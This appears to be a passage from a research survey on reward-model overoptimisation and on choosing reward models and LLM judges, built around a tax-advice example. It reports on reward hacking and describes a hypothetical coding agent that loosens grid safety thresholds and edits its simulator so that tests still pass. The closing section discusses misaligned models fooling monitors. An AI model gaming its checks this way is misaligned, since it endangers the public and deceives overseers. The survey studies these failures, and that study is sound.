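The argument uses an idealised model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses suitable. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and give no information about other responses. The best of m normal draws lies at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so the data cap the gain at around √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations. The KL budget separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations.

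The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the comparisons. The returns are small. If every response suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 per cent.

The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Any decline must therefore come from reward models that are worse than this estimate.

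Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, but plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the test can't distinguish between them. For the larger proxies, the square root did better when the labels contained no noise. With noisy labels, it explained as little as 94.7 per cent, below the range of 97 to 99 reported in the abstract. The researchers only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs to be tested on policies that training has changed.

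### Rare but enormous errors

So far the limit has depended on how far the policy moves, but a policy can sometimes gain a huge proxy score while hardly moving. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the target and X is the error. They call the error *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, as 1/t³ does. The error is *light-tailed* if that chance shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^−t.

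Suppose the tax company's policy learns to give one answer in 100 that scores more than 1,000 points too high. The average proxy score rises by about 10 points or more. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were to begin with.

| New behaviour | KL cost if the tail is 1/t³ | KL cost if the tail is e^−t |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000, once in 100 answers | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Error above 1,000,000, once in 100,000 answers | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

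If the proxy is heavy-tailed, the policy can keep the same gain in score with an ever smaller KL divergence from the original policy by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. Nearly all its other answers stay the same, so true quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With a light-tailed proxy, limiting the KL divergence also limits the score.

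The protective half of the result needs more assumptions. The policy that maximises score minus β × KL multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the total to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, restates this standard formula. Since the score U is the sum of true quality V and error X, the multiplier is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so good outputs become more common however much the policy also favours errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that V and X both have light tails and V has no upper bound. If X is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(X/β) can be infinite, in which case no policy maximises the objective.

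Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is weak. It fails, for example, when effort spent on wording leaves less for checking the law, so light tails alone don't rule out a decline.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed for the smaller model and ambiguous for the larger. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of answers would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error without proving it, and later reward models may behave differently. Even where the harmful policies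 exist, training won't necessarily find them.

### Catastrophe and Goldilocks

The damage in these experiments was limited to worse answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider an agent that acts in the world, knows its environment thoroughly and picks whatever policy maximises a fixed proxy. They call the proxy consequentialist because it scores only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes, which would probably lead to a blackout.

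They define catastrophe by comparing an agent's performance with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment, which does little good or harm because even causing serious damage takes skill. The second is an agent that skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward, which does far worse. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

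Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome it aims at, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability close to the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A label on a pair of outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

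We divide by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the proxy identifies only one safe outcome, that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must contain something like a long contingency plan.

A few million comparisons would be costly but possible. The paper's much more alarming conclusion rests on larger estimates. For the coding agent, an outcome is a history of future prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify, and the plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue for these magnitudes but do not measure them.

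The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one blackout is bad would then not help predict whether the next one is, but a trained reward model is useful because it generalises. A second version of the theorem lets the proxy generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that such generalisation helps little when similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. They leave open what happens if a reward model learns something general, such as that people dislike losing power. The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is.

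The counterpart, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a weaker agent. A KL penalty keeps its choice of policy close to a random choice among the policies that look best without any information from the designer. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy that fits within them, and some strength of optimisation, for which the agent does better than that random choice. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the policies that look equally good without information are sometimes truly better than others.

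The law is only a claim that a suitable proxy and strength exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them or guarantee that the proxy already in use is suitable. Both results assume a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, so neither covers a developer who keeps correcting it.

### Holding the policy back

Most remedies that change the optimiser rely on information the proxy already contains. They can keep the policy away from the proxy's errors for longer, but it will still reach them with enough further optimisation.

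The KL penalty is the commonest. It restrains the policy without judging quality. As *GARDO* points out, if two outputs were equally likely at the start, the proxy score alone decides which becomes more likely. An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the consequence visible. A prompt has three possible answers. Their starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. At the start the proxy usually picks the better answer, but the rare third answer has the highest score and the lowest quality. Applying the formula for the best penalised policy gives these averages:

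| Penalty β | Probability of the third answer | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

A well-chosen penalty helps, but choosing it requires the numbers in the last column, which the developer can't see. None of the errors here is large, and their distribution isn't heavy-tailed.

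Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The policy only settled earlier on the same curve, much as if they had stopped training early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Early stopping* is simpler still. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and the proxy was the model being trained, given a prompt to grade outputs. Expert scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied considerably between runs. For the stories, stopping at the last good checkpoint gave 8 per cent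 of the improvement achieved by training directly on expert scores. For the plans, it gave 39 per cent.

A KL penalty that compares actions can also miss a large change in the situations an agent meets. An agent might take 1,000 steps and differ from the starting policy only in the first, when it always opens the folder that contains the tests. The starting policy did this 1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the steps, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is about 0.005 nats, yet the agent now spends nearly the whole task in situations that the starting policy rarely met. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), propose penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures in this example is about 4.6 nats, so the penalty would reflect the change. According to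 Kwa and colleagues, however, the heavy-tail problem also affects a KL penalty on occupancy.

That problem calls for a different measure of distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. The higher the order, the more it penalises making a rare output much more common. At order 2, the two heavy-tailed behaviours in the earlier table have divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, compared with 0.15 and 0.0003 under KL, so more extreme behaviour no longer reduces the measured distance.

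Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence bounds the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward using strings of tokens, higher orders of the divergence kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did. But this bound only limits how much the policy can gain from errors in the proxy, so the policy may still produce a bad answer whose score is modestly inflated.

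### Distrusting doubtful scores

Another approach reduces the influence of scores that are likely to be wrong. A developer can train several reward models and use their lowest score, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. If three models score an answer 9, 8 and 2, using the 2 discourages the policy from repeating it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' simulated set-up. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploited features which every member wrongly rewarded. For example, if all three models favour long answers, they will all score a long, bad one too highly. An ensemble therefore postpones the decline by removing individual models' errors, but the errors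 they share can still cause it later.

Ono and colleagues want to avoid training several models. Their method builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a scoring error that changes the advantage's sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

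A typical reward model turns each answer into a list of features and takes a weighted sum of them. Ono and colleagues compute the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average

Ono and colleagues then multiply the answer's update by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error they want to guard against. For example, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 whose features lie 2 units from the average has a radius of 0.25, so with ε = 0.1 the update keeps 60 per cent of its strength. If the advantage were only 0.1, the radius would be 0.05 and the multiplier −1. They do not cut negative multipliers off at zero, so training would then reverse the update.

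On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, with a larger model again as the gold judge, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of an ensemble and two other robust methods. It adds little overhead because it needs neither new reward models nor the old training data. Its limits resemble those of ensembles. When a reward model scores a worthless feature very highly, the resulting advantage is large and its sign is hard to flip, so the method leaves most of that error uncorrected.

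### Refreshing the proxy

New judgements of the policy's latest outputs do add information. The idea is to train for a while, collect fresh labels, update the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. If the developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

b × d × log k

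With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, four stages would add about 1.9 to the peak score of 1.36. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The prediction must fail when the stages become very short. Using more stages also doesn't reduce the losses from noise, because in Gao and colleagues' interpretation those affect a.

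Ye and Benton tried updating the proxy with an expert's written assessments. In one version, a strong model used a few of these assessments to rewrite the proxy's grading rubric after each round. In another, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the assessments in full. The percentages below are shares of the improvement from training directly on expert scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements.

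| Proxy | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, stopped at its peak | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on new assessments | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

New rubrics helped little after the first round, and for the experiment plans they did no better than the fixed proxy. Fine-tuning made a larger difference, but the content of the feedback mattered. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story proxy on the expert's numerical scores alone, the policy overoptimised it sooner than it did a proxy trained on the full assessments, and the proxy's agreement with the expert dropped rapidly. Presumably, an explanation of why a story is weak helps the proxy judge other stories more than a score does.

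Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse once it had set in, so a developer shouldn't count on repairing the policy later with a better proxy. In their rubric experiments, they used most of the expert judgements to watch for the decline and choose between prompts.

Refreshing the proxy can raise peak quality, but only as the expert judges it. If the expert prefers ornate prose, each update makes the proxy match that preference more closely. Even when training directly on the expert's scores, Ye and Benton had to stop early because the models collapsed into a narrow range of outputs.

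### Optimising without training

These remedies all apply during training, but a developer can also exploit a proxy's errors without changing the policy's parameters, by sampling several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. In the example with three answers, doing this with 4 samples raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. With 16 samples the average is only 0.76, and with 64 it is 0.54, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the third answer, which is bad but scores highest. The KL divergence at 16 samples is 1.0 nat, well under the bound of 1.8, because many of the draws are identical and tie. On the invented scaling curve, by contrast, 16 samples were still far from the peak.

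Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to danger. Wahi makes the general point that a policy may move far in directions where the proxy is accurate, or move slightly and reach an error near its starting point. True quality also does not always rise and then fall under a flawed proxy. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection among outputs, in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover.

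Selection also adds to the optimisation already done in training. If the tax company stops training at the peak and then shows customers whichever of 16 drafts the same reward model scores highest, it is optimising past the point where it meant to stop.

Revising a prompt can have the same effect. In Wahi's earlier work on a production system, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A revised prompt applies to every later input, though a developer can read and reverse it more easily than a change spread over billions of parameters. Limiting the length of each edit gives less protection than a KL penalty, because one added line can completely alter the system's behaviour.

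## How should a developer choose a reward model or a judge?

A developer can choose from more than a hundred public reward models or train new ones, but it's impractical to train a policy on each. Developers usually compare them by *ranking accuracy* instead, the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The tax company compared its two judges this way. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on pairs, or 25 per cent when choosing the best of four answers.

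A developer choosing a reward model or a judge wants to know how good a policy will be after training on its scores, or how good the answers selected using those scores will be.

### Does accuracy predict the result?

Early evidence suggested that a reward model's accuracy loosely predicts the quality of a policy optimised against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from one Llama 3 model by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data. They used each reward model in turn as the gold judgement, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then compared the gains in gold score. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the result of this comparison was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO),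 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

The composition of the test set mattered a little. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Taking the test answers from the same model as the policy did not consistently help. But every reward model in this experiment came from the same Llama model as the policy and differed only in how noisy its labels were, whereas developers usually choose among reward models that differ in many more ways.

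*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared a more realistic range of reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. In most items, the reward model must pick the one acceptable answer out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. A smaller set uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over the others.

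For best-of-n, the benchmark predicted results well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT and had each of 113 reward models choose one. Across seven sets of test questions, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

For reinforcement learning, a reward model's benchmark score worked only as a coarse filter. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to roughly the level of the directly trained version, so a developer would have gained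 little by insisting on the top scorer.

That result held only when the reward model suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a pretrained model with Tulu but was trained differently afterward. Policies trained with these reward models did much worse, and often did not improve at all. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap between model lineages, and other reward-model benchmarks did not reveal it either.

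Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch but do not isolate how the mismatch causes it. One plausible reason is that a reward model is most reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. In best-of-n, the reward model chooses once among answers from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy in response to the reward model's scores, so small errors can accumulate. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its data and training settings) to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

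Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models and found that replacing the commonly used Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size improved accuracy by 3 to 14 per cent. They measured accuracy on the first version of RewardBench and did not train any policies. A developer whose policy is a Llama model could therefore get a more accurate reward model by switching to another family, but end up with a worse policy after reinforcement learning.

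### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Ranking accuracy measures only whether one score is higher than another, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues study this through *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, training does little to make any answer more likely than another.

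The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. In each small step, training changes an answer's parameter in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the tax model has four possible answers to a question, and the company is choosing between reward models A and B. The numbers are invented.

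| Answer | Probability | Quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 20% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Correct but incomplete | 40% | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | 40% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Gibberish | one in a million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reward model A orders all six possible pairs correctly. Reward model B ranks the wrong answer above the incomplete one, which is its only error, so its accuracy is 83 per cent. Both use the full range from 0 to 1, but A uses nearly all of it to separate gibberish from everything else, and the policy hardly ever writes gibberish. The variance of the scores is about 0.0002 under A and 0.086 under B. The formula gives the complete answer a push of 0.005 under A and 0.112 under B. At the start of training, average quality rises about seven times as fast under B, despite its error.

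Multiplying A's scores by 25 would fix this example. Some algorithms similarly rescale the scores within each group of answers, but this also magnifies any noise. A real reward model that separates likely answers by only 0.02 may have errors of about that size.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the proxy reward across the policy's answers, raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times higher. The bound holds for increases in the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. They also prove that a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

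The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a larger reward model as the gold judgement. One proxy was the gold model with the gaps between its scores compressed, so it was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance. It raised the gold score more slowly than proxies that ordered only about 60 to 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one proxy even did better than the uncompressed gold model. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.83 for variance and −0.40 for accuracy. The average of the two predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, and the comparison covered only a handful of reward models.

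High variance isn't enough, because a reward model that scores at random also spreads its scores widely. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in proxy score, but it was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise as much. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the gains from less accurate proxies that work fast at first level off sooner, and further training may then lead to reward hacking. For best-of-n, the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

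### Errors that harm and errors that help

The same formula shows that a developer should not weight every wrong score equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by how they affect the true reward during training.

Two types of reward error are usually *benign*. The first is an error that leaves a bad answer's score below the policy's average. The answer still gets a negative push, so it rarely matters whether it scores 0.1 or 0.3 when the average is 0.6. The second is an error on an answer that the policy almost never gives. The push is multiplied by the answer's probability, so the error has little effect for a long time. But a rare answer with an enormous score can still dominate the optimum, as the heavy-tailed examples showed. Shang and colleagues limit scores to a fixed range and prove their result only for a limited training time.

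*Harmful* errors include scoring a bad answer above the best one, which teaches the policy to produce the bad answer. A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if it is common at the start of training, because it can take up most of the policy's probability and delay the discovery of better answers.

That delay also explains how an error can help. Suppose a complete tax answer is worth 1 and has a 1 per cent probability, an answer without the filing deadline is worth 0.8 and has a 30 per cent probability, and all other answers are worth −1. With correct scores, the average is −0.44. The push is 0.014 for the complete answer and 0.372 for the one without the deadline, about 26 times as much. The policy therefore learns to leave out the deadline, the complete answer becomes even rarer, and training can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the answer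 without the deadline −1, only the complete answer scores above the average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

The proof assumes that changing one answer's parameter doesn't affect the others. In a language model, learning to write an incomplete answer may well make the complete one more likely, and Shang and colleagues show that this kind of similarity between answers can remove the obstacle. They found both patterns when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while all-or-nothing scoring taught it both. For some other pairs, half marks worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

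Shang and colleagues used their classification to define *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers didn't consistently help. The correlations are lower than in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, perhaps because these 13 reward models differed in more than label noise.

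The new metric takes little compute, since the developer only has to sample answers from the policy and score them. But its rank correlation of 0.4 is too low for it to replace a trial run.

### Good agreement, poor choices

Developers often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with reference scores over a whole dataset. This correlation can be high even if the judge can't tell which answer to a given question is best. Suppose a judge gives 9 to every answer to an easy tax question and 3 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores will correlate well with an accountant's, because answers to easy questions are mostly better. But it can only pick at random among four answers to the same question, since it gives them all the same score.

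In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 after Landesberg removed differences between prompts. About three-quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores, and four-fifths of the variance in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts.

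The judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choice. Landesberg's main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. The judge's recovery was 21 per cent. If random choice gave an average quality of 60 and perfect choice gave 80, this judge's choices would average about 64.

Ties were a large part of the problem. Although the scale ran from 0 to 100, the judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67 per cent of the time. When Landesberg showed the judge two answers together and asked which was better, ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent and recovery on those pairs rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the recovery figures. Comparing every pair among four answers takes six calls,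 while scoring each answer separately takes four. In a stricter test that accounted for the extra calls, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring.

The choice of test answers can hide a judge's weakness at telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at distinguishing similar answers. Among five other judges, recovery ranged from 19 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 69 per cent for GPT-5.2, and every judge's correlation was lower within prompts than overall. He estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to get half the possible gain from best-of-4 on data like this.

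Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the dataset, and he notes that they too are proxies for quality. He tested only selection, but the problem probably carries over to training methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, because those methods learn nothing from answers with equal scores. The overall correlation may be the right number for a developer who only wants to rank whole models by average performance.

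### How the developer asks for a judgement

A judge's usefulness also depends on the form of its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions that each had their own rubric. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, and it either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10.

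The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight. If one answer states the filing deadline exactly and another only mentions that one exists, a true/false judge may pass both, whereas a judge that gives ratings could score them 9 and 5. In all eight settings, ratings produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts.

Policies trained on ratings had a higher average score than those trained on true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, but in only three of the eight with the weaker one. Yet the stronger judge's ratings agreed with the gold labels less often than its true/false verdicts did in all four settings. A developer who chose the format by accuracy would have picked true/false for this judge and usually ended up with a slightly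 worse policy. This fits the results on reward variance, in which a less accurate signal can improve a policy more because it separates the answers better.

The differences are small. One of the larger ones was a rise from 0.557 to 0.589, and many are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The final scores may also be biased, because they came from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the stronger judge. Ratings and true/false verdicts came from the same judge, so a simple preference for that family would not favour either format. But ratings transmit more of the judge's preferences, so if the grader shares them, its scores would favour ratings.

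Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the best policies in 12 of 16 settings, perhaps because a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. Asking about all the criteria in one call is cheaper, but it gave better policies than separate calls in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the weaker judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list.

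### Bias that depends on who the judge is

A judge's errors also depend on its relation to the models it grades. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024, cited by Malik and colleagues) reported that language models can recognise their own outputs and favour them. Li and colleagues (2026, cited by Zhang and colleagues) describe *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model.

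This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, because the developer is comparing different answers in each case. Suppose a judge adds one point to everything written by its own family. During training, all the answers come from the same policy, so the extra point is as harmless as a reward model's constant five-point error. But if the developer compares its own model, which deserves 6.5, with a competitor's, which deserves 7, the extra point wrongly puts its own model ahead, 7.5 to 7. The same problem arises when the developer compares two of its own candidates and only one learned from the judge's outputs.

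Errors that the judge shares with the policy do not cancel in this way. If both were trained on web pages that give last year's tax threshold, the judge will mark down the occasional answer with the right figure, and training will make that answer rarer. An unrelated judge is more likely to catch the mistake, although it may have been trained on the same pages. It therefore makes sense to train with a reward model close to the policy and to check the results with an evaluator as unrelated to the policy as possible.

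Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence that they are right when they share errors. If two judges each get 20 of 100 true/false questions wrong and their errors are independent, they agree on about 68 questions and are right on 94 per cent of those. If they instead have 15 of their errors in common, they agree on 90 questions but are right on only 83 per cent of those.

Developers can't assume that reward models with different names make independent errors. Ahrabian and colleagues reported that, in December 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on the first RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. They did not measure how many errors these models shared, but a common origin is a reason to check. Even the gold labels that Zhang and colleagues used came from a majority vote of three models, two of them made by OpenAI.

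Research conclusions can also change with the judge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested whether selecting the most informative pairs of answers for labelling works better than choosing pairs at random. They trained small models on preferences that a judge supplied during training. With a weak judge, the trained models often won more than 90 per cent of that judge's comparisons with their starting versions, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 per cent.

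The comparison between methods also depended on the judge. For Qwen3-1.7B, selected pairs did worse than random ones under the weak judge and GPT-5-mini, and about the same under a strong reward model. In some fragile cases, careful selection prevented a collapse in general ability, but it didn't meaningfully raise the win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long. A developer who used one judge and reported only win rates would have missed both the disagreement between judges and the effect on general ability.

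### What a sound procedure would test, and its cost

Developers should test a reward model or judge in a way that matches how they will use its scores. For best-of-n, the tests should measure how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. For reinforcement learning, the scores must also differ enough to tell the policy's answers apart, and the reward model should suit both the model the policy was trained from and the prompts used in training.

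Suppose the tax company has ten candidates. It could draw 200 questions from real use and have its current policy write four answers to each. At half an hour per answer, the accountants would need 400 hours to grade all 800, or somewhat less because the four answers to a question involve the same part of the statute. Grading takes the most work, but the company can use the same labels to test every candidate and later to correct the chosen judge's error rates. Scoring the answers takes only 800 calls per candidate, or 1,200 if a judge compares every pair of answers to the same question.

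The company can use these scores to calculate each candidate's accuracy within questions, rate of ties and recovery. For reinforcement learning, it would also calculate the reward variance, after putting all the candidates on a common scale. Measuring variance doesn't require gold labels, so the company can estimate it from thousands of extra questions.

A sample of this size, like the 200 labelled pairs earlier, can rule out poor candidates but can't reliably rank the good ones. This may not matter much for reinforcement learning, since the decent reward models that Malik and colleagues tried produced similar results.

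No offline measure tested so far predicts the result of reinforcement learning well enough to replace a trial. The company could run a short training three times with each of the best three candidates, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance. It should judge the nine resulting policies with an evaluator from another model family and with ordinary benchmarks, which can reveal a loss of general ability that does not show up in a win rate. Having the accountants grade 100 answers from each policy would take up to another 450 hours. The company could save most of that time by having them grade only the policies on which the other evaluators disagree, but it might miss errors that those evaluators share.

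Short trials favour reward models that improve the policy quickly, which are not always the ones that keep improving it longest. A developer planning a long training run should extend at least one trial towards the planned length. It should also repeat the cheaper tests when the policy has changed substantially, since a reward model that clearly separated the old policy's answers may give the new policy's answers nearly equal scores.

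## Which proxies should be trained on, and which kept for testing?

The tax company now has a program that checks figures, a reward model, a judge from another model family and a panel of accountants. It could use any of these evaluators as a training signal, or keep one out of training and use it only to decide which finished model to release. In 2025 the AI researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses have quite different effects, and that the second is not just a milder way of optimising for the same score.

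### Discarding failures or training on them

In MacDermott's example, a model is *aligned* if its aims are the ones its developer intended. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, gives his numbers. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to fool, because a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to turn a fail into a pass.

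Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, discards any model that fails, and tries again. We can find the result by counting what happens to 1,000 models made this way.

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
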